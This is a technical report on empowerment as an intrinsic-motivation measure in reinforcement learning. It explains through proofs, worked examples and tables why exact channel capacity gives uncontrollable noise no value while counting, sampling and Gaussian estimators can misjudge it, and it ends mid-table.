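# Why channel-capacity empowerment resists noise in theory but its practical estimators do not

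## What empowerment is and what counts as noise

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a program, can influence what it will later perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a way to evaluate situations without reference to a particular task. Other things being equal, a situation is better the more the agent could do in it with effects it would perceive. They took the quantity from communication theory, where it measures how much information a noisy line can carry. Under that definition, variation the agent cannot control adds nothing, so a screen that flickers on its own is worth no more than a blank one. But *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the exact quantity "notoriously expensive to compute", and people who build such agents usually have to use an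 approximation, which may be affected by noise.

Accurate estimates of empowerment matter because some researchers propose empowerment as a goal, either for an agent acting on its own account or for an AI assistant that should increase its user's empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) discusses work on such assistants. An assistant with a faulty estimate could surround its user with meaningless variety or fail to protect control that the user really has.

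### Agents, states and two rooms

Most work on empowerment since the mid-2010s belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the standard vocabulary. An agent in state s takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s' with transition probability p(s'|s,a), and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent learns by adjusting its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to maximize its total reward over time. Because an agent may sense only part of the state, the early papers work with sensor readings, and S' below stands for whatever the agent observes next.

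Two imaginary rooms serve as examples. In the lever room, each of the agent's four actions pulls a different lever, and each lever lights a different lamp. In the screen room, the same four actions do nothing, and a screen shows one of sixteen images, picked at random every moment.

### Four quantities from information theory

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

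Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The screen, with sixteen equally likely images, has 4 bits, and the lamps have 2 bits if the agent pulls levers at random.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, when one already knows a second variable. For the next state given the action it is

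H(S'|A) = −Σ p(a) Σ p(s'|a) log₂ p(s'|a)

The noise term, H(S'|A), is zero in the lever room because the action determines which lamp lights. In the screen room it is still 4 bits, because knowing the action doesn't help predict the image. Most disputes over approximations to empowerment are about what happens to this term.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A)

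The lever room gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and the screen room gives 4 − 4 = 0 bits. Mutual information is always zero when two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so we can write it as H(A) − H(A|S'), which measures how much seeing the outcome helps an observer guess the action. Many practical methods start from this form because there are usually far fewer actions to guess among than states.

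Mutual information has one drawback as a measure of control: it depends on how the agent happens to behave. If the agent always pulls the first lever, the same lamp always lights, H(S') is zero and so is the mutual information, though the other three levers work as well as ever. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(a) of I(A;S')

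For the lever room, the maximum is 2 bits, which the agent reaches by choosing each lever with equal probability. For the screen room, it is zero whatever the agent does. Klyubin and colleagues also point out that mutual information does not distinguish cause from effect, while capacity assumes complete control over the input and so measures influence in only one direction, from action to sensor.

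### Empowerment over one step and over many

The empowerment of a state is the capacity of the channel from the agent's action to its next observation, starting from that state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S'|s)

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), the three originators' second paper that year, explains the idea in plain terms. An agent has no control if its hundred actions all lead to the same perceived result. It has two options, or 1 bit of empowerment, when it can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart.

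Many actions take time to show their effect, so the general definition covers n steps. It treats a whole sequence of actions as a single large action and reads the sensor only at the end:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ;Sₙ|s)

The originators computed empowerment for an agent on an endless square grid that could step in four directions or stay put, and that sensed its own position. Its empowerment over n steps is log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), the logarithm of the number of cells within reach. That is about 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. The agent can choose from 3,125 five-step sequences, but they end in only 61 different cells.

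Adding up one-step empowerment values does not give multi-step empowerment. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a device that takes two binary actions and then displays 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first action has no visible effect when the agent takes it. If the first action was random and the agent has forgotten it, knowing the second does not help an observer predict the display. The two actions together determine the display, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit while the one-step terms are both zero.

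The action sequences in this definition are open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses every action in advance and observes the world only at the end. In a closed-loop version, later actions can respond to what has happened so far. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) report in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first eight years, that nearly all calculations up to then were open-loop because the mathematics is much simpler.

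### Scoring a state and acting on the score

The distribution p(a) that appears in the maximum is called the source distribution, and it is easy to confuse with the agent's policy. They have different jobs. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin and colleagues ask the reader to imagine removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left, with a source of pure randomness driving its actuators. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state", as opposed to a model of what anyone will do. An agent that sits in the lever room and never touches a lever still has 2 bits of empowerment. (The 2005 papers do add that the maximising distribution is the one to follow if the aim is to push as much information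 as possible into one's own sensors, but that is a different aim from being in an empowered state.)

The randomness of the source has to be independent of everything else. Suppose the screen holds each picture for two moments, and the agent picks its action by looking at the picture. A log of its actions and the pictures that followed would show a strong correlation even though no action changed anything, because the earlier picture is a common cause of both. Salge and colleagues accept estimates from recorded data only where one can rule out such common causes and any influence from sensor back to action.

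Once every state has a score, an agent can use the scores as rewards. If an agent in a corridor between the lever room and the screen room receives E(s') as its reward for each state s' it enters, it will learn to walk to the levers. The original proposal describes this as seeking out the parts of the world where the channel from action to sensor is less noisy. It also mentions that an agent can gain empowerment by changing its sensors and actuators, and the first experiments with evolving sensors took that approach.

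Later implementations often combine scoring and acting. In Belikov's account, the agent receives a reward of log p(s'|s,a) − log p(s'|s) for each transition, which is higher the more its action raised the probability of the outcome. In the lever room, if the agent chooses levers with equal probability, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits on every pull. In the screen room it is log₂ 1/16 − log₂ 1/16 = 0. The average reward is the mutual information under the agent's current policy, which cannot exceed E(s). No policy can maximise E(s) itself, because it depends only on the state, the dynamics and the available actions. In practice, "empowerment maximisation" means training a policy to approach the capacity of its current state, to visit states where the capacity is high, or both.

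### Three kinds of noise

The literature uses "noise" for several different things, and they do not all affect empowerment in the same way. The table shows calculations, in bits, for some variations on the two rooms. They assume that the agent is equally likely to choose each action, which achieves the capacity in each of these cases.

| Situation | Entropy of next observation | Noise term | Empowerment |
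|---|---|---|---|
| Four levers, four lamps | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Random screen, actions without effect | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Levers and random screen in one room | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Levers that work the wrong lamp one time in ten | 2 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| Levers that work, but a sensor that misreads the lamp one time in ten | 2 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| A button that switches a still screen to one of fifteen other images at random | 2.95 | 1.95 | 1 |

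Exogenous variation is change in the world that does not depend on the agent's actions, like the weather or the random screen. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) splits the state into exogenous and endogenous parts, and gives conditions under which learning on the endogenous part alone takes fewer trials. Exact empowerment separates the two in a similar way, without anyone having to specify which part is which. Moving the screen into the lever room triples the entropy of what the agent sees but leaves its empowerment at 2 bits. Exogenous variation does reduce empowerment when it hides the effects of actions, as glare from the screen would if it made the lamps hard to tell apart.

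Randomness in the effect of an action does reduce empowerment when it makes the outcomes of different actions overlap, because the agent then has less control. If the levers slip one time in ten, the agent loses about a third of its empowerment. With the button in the last row, the agent controls whether the picture changes but not what it changes to. Its empowerment is exactly 1 bit, for the choice between pressing and not pressing, and the 3.9 bits of randomness in each press add nothing. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) also distinguishes noise that belongs to certain states from noise that the agent itself induces. Self-induced noise has been a hard test for methods that try to filter out whatever the agent cannot affect.

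Sensor error makes the agent's observations less accurate without making the world less controllable. It still lowers empowerment, because the channel ends at the sensor. Levers that slip at the same rate lower it by the same amount, so the two cannot be distinguished by capacity alone. Salge and colleagues use a single term for "the combined acting/sensing noise" when they model continuous movements. A missing sensor can have a similar effect to a bad one. In the original grid experiments, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits near a box that the agent could push, but only if the agent could perceive the box. Otherwise it stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box.

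### The noisy television

Empowerment's resistance to noise is attractive largely because curiosity, a popular alternative, lacks it. Curiosity-driven agents are usually rewarded for errors in their own predictions, for instance by −log p(s'|s,a), which is large when the outcome surprises them. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that in a random environment the expected reward is the entropy of the transition even if the agent's model is perfect. Empowerment subtracts this entropy as noise. Once it has learned how the levers work, a curiosity-driven agent earns nothing in the lever room but continues to earn 4 bits a step in front of the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this difficulty, now called the noisy-television problem, back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's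 work of 1991. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action to change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently. One attempted cure is to predict only features that help to identify the agent's own action. This should filter out leaves moving in a breeze, the example in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), but it fails when the agent can change the channel itself. The problem is still a standard test. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30-by-30 grid in which half the cells show 200 random binary pixels, redrawn on every visit, so no amount of training brings the prediction error there below a fixed floor.

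Empowerment has its own weakness. An empowerment agent can get stuck flipping a switch that has many settings and works every time, much as a prediction-error agent gets stuck watching static. Belikov compares this to a video-game habit. Salge and colleagues see empowerment more as a complement to curiosity than a competitor, because it ranks states whose local dynamics the agent already knows and gives the agent no particular reason to learn about the rest.

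## Why exact empowerment gives uncontrollable noise no value, 2005 to 2012

In the 2005 proposal, the definition of empowerment already gives uncontrollable noise no value, so there is no separate theorem about it. Klyubin and colleagues let the agent treat actions as one logical action if they produce the same probability distribution over sensor readings. Two buttons that produce static with the same distribution therefore count as one action, even though no two bursts of static look alike.

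The proposal applies this idea to the evolution of sensors. If sensing is a burden and an animal lives in total darkness, selection for empowerment favours losing the eyes. If the animal can make a flash that its eyes detect, selection favours keeping them, even if the flash has no other use. By the same reasoning, eyes fixed on a randomly flickering screen are worth no more than eyes in the dark. A simulation evolved sensors with up to twenty possible readings for an agent that took four steps on a grid around a signal source. The sensor reported which of its detectors had the strongest signal and broke ties at random, so a badly laid out sensor would have been noisy. Near the source, the best sensors still reached 4.322 bits, or log₂ 20, which is possible only if the agent can produce each of the twenty readings reliably. The best sensor for an agent starting 20 cells east and 20 cells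 north of the source reached 2.807 bits.

### The proof

Suppose the next observation has two parts, S' = (X, N). In a room with both levers and a random screen, X is the lamp that lights and N is the image on the screen. The assumption is that N is independent of the action and of X taken together, so that for every action

p(x, n|a) = p(x|a) p(n)

The chain rule for mutual information splits what the whole observation reveals about the action into two terms:

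I(A;X,N) = I(A;X) + I(A;N|X)

The second term measures how much the image would help someone guess the action if they already knew which lamp was lit. It equals H(N|X) − H(N|A,X). Under the assumption, knowing the lamp does not change the uncertainty about the image, and neither does knowing the lamp and the action. Both entropies equal H(N), the term is zero, and

I(A;X,N) = I(A;X)

The assumption doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so this equality holds for every source distribution p(a). The two sides therefore have the same maximum, and empowerment is exactly the same with the screen as without it. In the screen room, where actions have no effect, X is constant and the maximum is zero.

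The argument holds for any amount of noise. A million images would add about 20 bits to both the entropy of the observation and the noise term subtracted from it. The argument also holds when N is predictable. Static, a film that plays regardless of what the agent does, and an object that never moves all add no empowerment. In the grid experiments of Klyubin and colleagues, an agent near an immovable box had a five-step empowerment between 5.86 and 5.93 bits, and letting the agent perceive the box did not change the value anywhere on the map.

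The proof requires only the weaker assumption that I(A;N|X) is zero, which means that N gives no information about the action beyond what X already gives. N may still depend on X, and through X on the action, so the proof covers much of the noise that the agent itself causes.

### Noise that the agent can switch on

If the agent in the screen room has a working switch, one action turns the screen on to show one of sixteen images at random, and the other leaves it blank. The agent now influences what appears, so the noise is no longer independent of the action. But if X is whether the screen is on, an observer who knows X learns nothing more about the action from the particular image. The second term is therefore zero again, and the empowerment is 1 bit, as it was for the button that changed a still picture.

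The entropies give the same answer. If the agent uses the switch half the time, the observation has 3 bits of entropy, made up of 1 bit for on or off plus 4 bits of image half the time. Subtracting the noise term of 2 bits leaves 1 bit. With a million images, the two entropies would be about 11 and 10 bits, and the difference would still be 1. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the action, so an agent with two actions can have at most 1 bit of one-step empowerment, and an agent with four can have at most 2, whatever the display shows.

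Suppose a television has four channels, and each shows random images from the same set of sixteen. Changing the channel changes the picture but not the probability of each image, so empowerment is zero. Now suppose each channel has its own four of the sixteen images. If the agent picks each channel equally often, the picture still has 4 bits of entropy, but it now identifies the channel. The noise term falls to 2 bits and empowerment rises to 2 bits.

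The taxi problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, has this kind of self-inflicted noise. A taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers the passenger to another, but it moves in a random direction 20 per cent of the time. After a delivery, the taxi returns to the centre and a new passenger appears with a random starting point and destination. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, computed three-step empowerment for all 500 states. It ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats across the states they plotted. It was higher near a waiting passenger and, with a passenger on board, near the destination, where the agent has an extra way to affect the world. The random draw of the next passenger adds nothing to the increase near the destination, for the same reason that the images add nothing to the value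 of the switch.

### Noise in the effects of actions

As with the slipping levers, noise lowers empowerment when it makes an action's result less predictable. Suppose an agent has two actions, and a lamp should be on after one and off after the other. If the result flips 10 per cent of the time, the noise term is 0.47 bits and the empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If it flips 1 per cent of the time, empowerment is 0.92 bits, and at 25 per cent it is only 0.19. At 50 per cent the lamp's state doesn't depend on the action, so the agent has no empowerment. Above 50 per cent empowerment rises again, because a result that flips 90 per cent of the time is as informative about the action as one that flips 10 per cent of the time.

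Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that capacity, strictly speaking, describes coding in the limit of many uses of a channel. With a capacity of 0.53 bits, an engineer could send a little over half a bit per action through this lamp, with as few errors as desired, by spreading a message over a long series of actions. The value does not mean that the agent controls about half of each outcome. An agent that acts only once cannot spread a message over many actions, so for a single action it is safer to read the number as a measure of how well the outcome identifies the action.

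The sensor can lose information about the agent's actions but cannot add any. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) separates the route from action to sensor into two stages, action to world and world to sensor. The capacity of the whole route cannot exceed that of either stage, and may be well below both. An agent could strongly influence things it cannot perceive, and acutely perceive things it cannot influence, yet have no empowerment.

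Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, simulated an agent that moves around a ring, suffers random internal damage and can pay for repairs from a budget, and calculated how its empowerment declines as this noise grows. The eight-by-eight grid of settings covered damage probabilities from 0 to 0.7 and repair costs from 0 to 7. Median two-step empowerment peaked at 2.32 bits and fell to zero as damage became frequent and repairs expensive.

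Some of that collapse follows from Tsiokos's definition, which counts only states from which the agent can be certain of staying both undamaged and solvent, and sets empowerment to zero wherever no such state exists. Two other results from the same simulated world are better evidence for the effect of noise itself. In the first, raising the noise lowered median empowerment from 1.66 to 1.15 bits while the number of viable states stayed at 64. In the second, every action was free, and a skill setting controlled how often the agent's moves went wrong. As skill rose over three levels, median empowerment rose from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits.

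### Noise that the agent can observe

The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the action and the outcome jointly, not just of each separately. Suppose a coin lands 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and a lamp lights if the two differ (X = A xor N). The lamp lights half the time whatever the agent does, so an agent that sees only the lamp has no empowerment. An agent that sees both the lamp and the coin can work out what its action did, and has 1 bit.

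In the chain rule, I(A;X) is now 0 and I(A;N|X) is 1 bit. Neither the coin nor the lamp alone gives any information about the action, but together they determine it. Capdepuy uses this example to show how much an agent can gain from information about its surroundings. The agent also gains when the noise is less extreme. If the lamp flips 10 per cent of the time and a warning light shows when it has flipped, seeing the light brings empowerment from 0.53 bits back to 1 bit.

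So observing noise can raise empowerment when the noise was obscuring an effect of the agent's action. An agent that pursues empowerment has good reason to look at the coin, but no such reason to look at the screen in the screen room, where there is no obscured effect to recover.

Empowerment can also change if the noise is known in advance. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) defines empowerment from a fully specified starting context, which includes the random bits that the world will later use. Every action then has one definite result, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. The screen room still scores zero on this definition, because the image is the same whichever action the agent takes. The television whose four channels all draw from the same sixteen images can score higher. If the agent knows in advance which image each channel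 is about to show, and the four images differ, it can choose among them and has 2 bits of empowerment, compared with zero without that knowledge.

The difference matters to anyone who computes empowerment in a simulator. Running each action once from a saved state with the same random seed, and counting the different results, treats the agent as if it knew the random outcomes in advance. If the simulator drew noise separately for each channel, this method would make the television appear controllable.

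### Causes and starting states

The agent that chose its actions by looking at the screen is an example of how a common cause can make the actions in a record appear to have influence when they have none.

An influence can also fail to show up in records. In an example that Capdepuy takes from earlier work by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, two variables, X and Y, both copy the result of a fair coin flip. A third variable, Z, is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match, so it is always 0 and appears to depend on nothing. If an experimenter sets Y independently of the coin, the coin turns out to control Z completely, with a flow of 1 bit.

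Tsiokos shows how a modeller could credit an agent with influence it does not have. In the example, an outside schedule determines the next state of the world, and the agent's actions have no effect. Calculated empowerment is 1 bit if the model wrongly treats the schedule as the agent's action, and 0 if it treats the schedule as part of the surroundings. The capacity is calculated correctly in both cases, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

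The definition rules out common causes by requiring the source of the actions to be independent of everything else. This independence is harder to guarantee when a program learns its source distribution from experience, as later methods do. Feedback also requires care, because it lets an observation influence the next action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle that case with directed information, a variant of mutual information that accounts for the order of events.

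The result also depends on what the agent knows about its starting state. Let R be the full state of the world at the start, and let K be some partial knowledge of it, which this literature calls a context. Salge and colleagues give the ordering

E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

where E_free is the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about where it starts, and the other two are averages over the contexts or states it might be in. The chain rule explains why. The action is independent of the starting state, so I(A;S') can be no larger than I(A;S',R), which equals I(A;S'|R). Knowing the starting state also allows a different source distribution for each state, which can only raise the total further. Capdepuy distinguishes these two benefits: the agent can better recognise the effects of its actions, and it can choose actions that suit the situation.

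Capdepuy's example is a corridor of three cells in which an agent can move left, move right or stay. From the middle cell it can reach three cells, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. From either end it can reach two, which gives 1 bit. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and does not know which, every action has two equally likely results, and empowerment falls to 0.58 bits. The corridor itself is deterministic, so the noise comes entirely from the agent's ignorance of where it started.

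Klyubin and colleagues found the same effect in a physical robot in 2008. A Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, while a noisy infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, which was sometimes a book. Depending on how finely they divided the angles and distances, empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits without information about the book, and between 0.61 and 2.15 bits with it. They then evolved a two-state memory that used only the robot's own actions and readings. Where the book made a significant difference, the memory tended to recover most of the gain by indirectly detecting the book.

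Empowerment without context can summarize an agent's general abilities, but it cannot guide the agent from place to place because it has the same value everywhere. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* makes this point when it recommends the context-dependent form for choosing actions. Pooling data from states in which the same action has different effects also makes estimates of empowerment too low, because those differences look like noise. In the coin-and-lamp example, the estimate would be zero, even though an agent that can see the coin has a full bit of control.

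Other agents raise the same difficulty. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure the empowerment of a person working alongside a robot by averaging over the robot's possible actions. Erratic robot behaviour that interferes with what the person is doing acts as noise and lowers the person's empowerment. The proof applies when equally erratic behaviour affects nothing the person does, so their empowerment stays the same.

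### Computing the maximum when the channel is known

When the probabilities p(s'|a) are known and there are finitely many actions and outcomes, the capacity can be computed with a standard procedure that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts from any source distribution that gives every action a nonzero probability, usually the uniform distribution, and repeats two steps.

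The first step measures how distinctive each action's results are, compared with the average results under the current source distribution:

d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) ln [p(s'|a) / p(s')]

The second step multiplies each p(a) by exp(d(a)) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which shifts probability towards the distinctive actions. The estimate of empowerment is the average of d(a) under the source distribution, and the procedure stops when that average no longer changes noticeably. Klyubin and colleagues ran it to a precision of 0.0001 bits. Salge and colleagues warn that an action that starts with zero probability can never gain any.

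In the screen room, every action gives the same distribution of outcomes as the average over actions, so every d(a) is zero. The source distribution therefore never changes, and the estimate is zero from the start. Noise that is independent of the actions cancels inside the logarithm because p(n) appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

In an example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions. Ninety-nine lead to one state, and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because the outcome is almost always the same. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can choose reliably between two outcomes. Starting from equal probabilities, the procedure finds the exact answer in one update. For the one unusual action, d(a) is ln 100, so the update multiplies its probability by 100. For the rest, the factor is 1/0.99. After rescaling,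 the unusual action has a probability of one half, and the other ninety-nine share the remaining half.

Jung and colleagues use this case to argue for capacity over mutual information under uniform actions, even though the latter would be easier to compute. Duplicate actions are common once an agent plans several steps ahead, because many sequences end in the same place. Jung and colleagues also calculated both quantities for a world with three states and two actions. The agent cannot leave state 3. From state 2, the two actions lead to different places at first, but most longer sequences end in state 3. The table gives the results as an effective number of outcomes, so 1 means no control and 2 means one bit.

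| Starting state and measure | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, uniform actions | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| State 1, capacity | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2, uniform actions | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| State 2, capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3, either measure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over five steps, the uniform measure for state 2 falls from 1 bit to 0.19 bits, although the agent can still choose between two distinct outcomes. Capacity stays at 1 bit because the maximisation gives the redundant sequences little weight. A fixed action distribution can therefore understate real control, sometimes severely. Like capacity, however, it gives no credit for a random screen, because the independence proof holds for every source distribution.

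When the actions differ in reliability but not in number, the gap between equal probabilities and the best source distribution is often small. Suppose one action lights a lamp half the time and the other never lights it. Equal probabilities give 0.311 bits. The best source distribution uses the unreliable action 40 per cent of the time and gives 0.322 bits.

The procedure needs much more computation as the horizon grows. An agent with five actions has nearly ten million ten-step sequences. For continuous states, Jung and colleagues draw sample outcomes for each sequence and compute each sample's probability under every other sequence, so the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions and five steps, scoring a single state involves about 9.8 million pairs of sequences, multiplied by the number of samples. The procedure also assumes that the transition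 probabilities are known, and an agent that has to estimate them from experience faces further errors.

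## Shortcuts for noiseless and constant-noise worlds, 2005 to 2014

Most of this computation disappears if the world has no randomness. In a deterministic world each action has one outcome, so p(s'|a) is 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others. The noise term H(S'|A) is therefore zero for every source distribution, and

E(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S') − H(S'|A)] = max over p(a) of H(S')

Entropy is highest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this by picking one action for each outcome it can reach and choosing among those actions with equal probability. If there are K different outcomes, each then has probability 1/K, and

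E(s) = −Σ (1/K) log₂ (1/K) = log₂ K

Salge and colleagues' 2013 survey gives this derivation, which replaces the iterative search for the best source distribution with a count of reachable states. The earlier figures for the lever room and the open grid are logarithms of such counts.

### Counting in mazes and block worlds

Early grid-world studies relied on this identity. In a 10-by-10 maze from 2005, which the survey reproduces, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, the base-2 logarithms of 11 and 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation looks only five steps ahead. In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found a similar correlation in *On Preferred States of Agents* between empowerment and closeness centrality, which measures how near a point in a network is to all the others.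 The correlation broke down when the world contained a pushable box beyond the agent's horizon.

Trying every sequence is still too slow over long horizons. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) used what they call sparse sampling. They tried 1,000 random fifteen-step sequences from each state and took the logarithm of the number of different end locations. This method misses outcomes that few sequences produce, because an outcome with probability p under random actions appears at least once in m samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. One of their test cases has ten outcomes, one with a probability of 91 per cent and nine with 1 per cent each. By that formula, 100 samples would include about 6.7 of the ten outcomes on average, which gives roughly 2.7 bits instead of 3.32.

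This was accurate enough to produce purposeful behaviour in a simulated world of blocks. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases, while a flying agent cleared blocks out of its way. An agent on the smaller side of a stream of lava usually bridged it with a block. Touching lava left an agent unable to move. It could then reach only one location, so its empowerment was zero, and agents therefore avoided lava without any explicit penalty for dying.

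Sparse sampling requires a deterministic world, where one visit to a state proves that the agent can reliably return to it by repeating the same actions. In a noisy world, the visit may have happened by chance. Salge and colleagues therefore restrict the method to deterministic worlds and direct readers to the Blahut–Arimoto procedure for noisy channels.

### Counting random outcomes

In the screen room, any of the sixteen images can follow any action. Counting reachable states therefore gives 16, or 4 bits after taking the logarithm, although the agent's empowerment is 0. The lever room still gets 2 bits, so an agent that used the count as its reward would leave the levers and sit in front of the screen. The table compares the two calculations, in bits, for situations from the beginning of the report.

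| Situation | Exact empowerment | Log of the number of reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Four levers, four lamps | 2 | 2 |
| Random screen, actions without effect | 0 | 4 |
| Levers and random screen in one room | 2 | 6 |
| Levers that work the wrong lamp one time in ten | 1.37 | 2 |
| A button that switches a still screen to one of fifteen other images at random | 1 | 4 |

A complete count can overestimate empowerment but never underestimate it, because log₂ K is at least H(S'), which is at least the mutual information. The count also ignores how probable each outcome is, so a lamp that lights once in a million tries counts as much as one that lights on command.

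When samples are limited, noise can hide real control as well as increase the agent's reward. Suppose the screen has a million images and the agent tries 1,000 sequences. Nearly every sequence ends with a different image, so the estimate is close to log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits. Adding four working levers to the room barely changes the estimate, because nearly all 1,000 outcomes are already different.

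The block-world experiments had some protection against this, because Salge and colleagues compared end states only by the agent's location. Blocks that changed colour at random would not have changed the count, but wind that pushed the agent about would have raised it. Choosing what to count can therefore remove exogenous variation, but only if the designer already knows which parts of the world the agent cannot control.

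### Why continuous worlds need noise

Counting fails in a different way when states are continuous. If an agent can set its position to any real number and read it back exactly, a single action can carry unlimited information, and empowerment is infinite. In a computer simulation, nearly every action sequence ends in a slightly different state. The count is about equal to the number of sequences tried, whatever the starting state, so it is useless for comparing states.

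One remedy is to divide the continuous range into bins, but the boundaries can make equivalent positions look different. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a uniform line, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.5 it can reach two bins, and from 1.0 only one, so it appears to have more control at 1.5.

Another remedy, used by Jung and colleagues, is to add a little Gaussian noise to deterministic simulators. They interpret this noise as the limited precision of the agent's actions or sensors. It determines how far apart two outcomes must be for an observer to distinguish them. Their sampling method, Monte Carlo integration, keeps the whole noise term because it lets the noise vary with the state and the action, but it was too slow to run on a robot in real time. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) replaced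 part of the sampling with an exact formula for comparing two Gaussians and tested the result on a simulated pendulum.

### Gaussian channels

A faster method assumes that the effects of actions are linear and that the noise is Gaussian. In the simplest case, the next observation is a single number:

S' = X + Z

X is the part due to the agent's actions, with variance P, and Z is independent noise with variance N. The continuous version of entropy, called differential entropy and written h, is ½ log₂(2πeV) for a Gaussian with variance V. The observation has variance P + N, and N remains once the action is known, so

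E = ½ log₂(2πe(P + N)) − ½ log₂(2πeN) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

P needs an upper limit, or the agent could space its actions so widely that noise would never matter. For a given limit, drawing actions from a Gaussian distribution achieves the capacity. If actions have no effect, P is zero and so is empowerment, however large N is.

In 2012, Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, extended this to several actions and sensors with the model S' = TA + Z, where the matrix T gives the effect of each action on each sensor. A standard matrix decomposition turns the problem into a set of separate channels with gains σᵢ. If each has noise variance N,

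E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ/N), where the Pᵢ add up to at most P

(The paper prints the gain without the square that the algebra requires.) The best allocation gives power to the strongest channel first and adds weaker ones as returns diminish. The calculation is quick enough to repeat for every state. In simulation, a controller that used this measure to select a pendulum's movements could swing it up and balance it.

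The pendulum tests set the noise variance to 1 in every state, a choice that can affect which states score highest. Only the ratio of power to noise enters the formula, so a tenfold error in the assumed noise has the same effect as a tenfold change in power. With low power, a state with one strong channel can score higher than a state with two moderate ones, and with high power the order can reverse. When the power limit in the tests was high, a new peak of empowerment appeared around the pendulum's lowest position, and the pendulum stayed there instead of swinging up.

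Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, derived the corresponding quantity for linear systems that change continuously, with noise in both the system and the sensor. They split the covariance of the final observation into a part Σ_c due to the control signal and a part Σ_n due to noise. With the missing factor of ½ restored, their expression is

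C = max ½ log₂(|Σ_c + Σ_n| / |Σ_n|)

where the bars denote determinants, which measure the overall spread. An extra sensor that picks up only independent noise multiplies both determinants by the same number and cancels, as the screen does in the exact definition. In their example, capacity levelled off as the control signal grew longer, because the system gradually forgot early inputs. Later work, including *Efficient Empowerment Estimation* (2020), learns Gaussian channels from samples.

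### When noise differs between states

Assuming the same noise everywhere leaves an agent without the information it needs to avoid noisy places. The example below compares two states using the scalar formula.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to actions, P | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance due to noise, N | 0.01 | 4 |
| Total variance, P + N | 1.01 | 4.25 |
| Entropy of next observation, bits | 2.05 | 3.09 |
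| Noise term, bits | −1.27 | 3.05 |
| Empowerment, bits | 3.33 | 0.04 |

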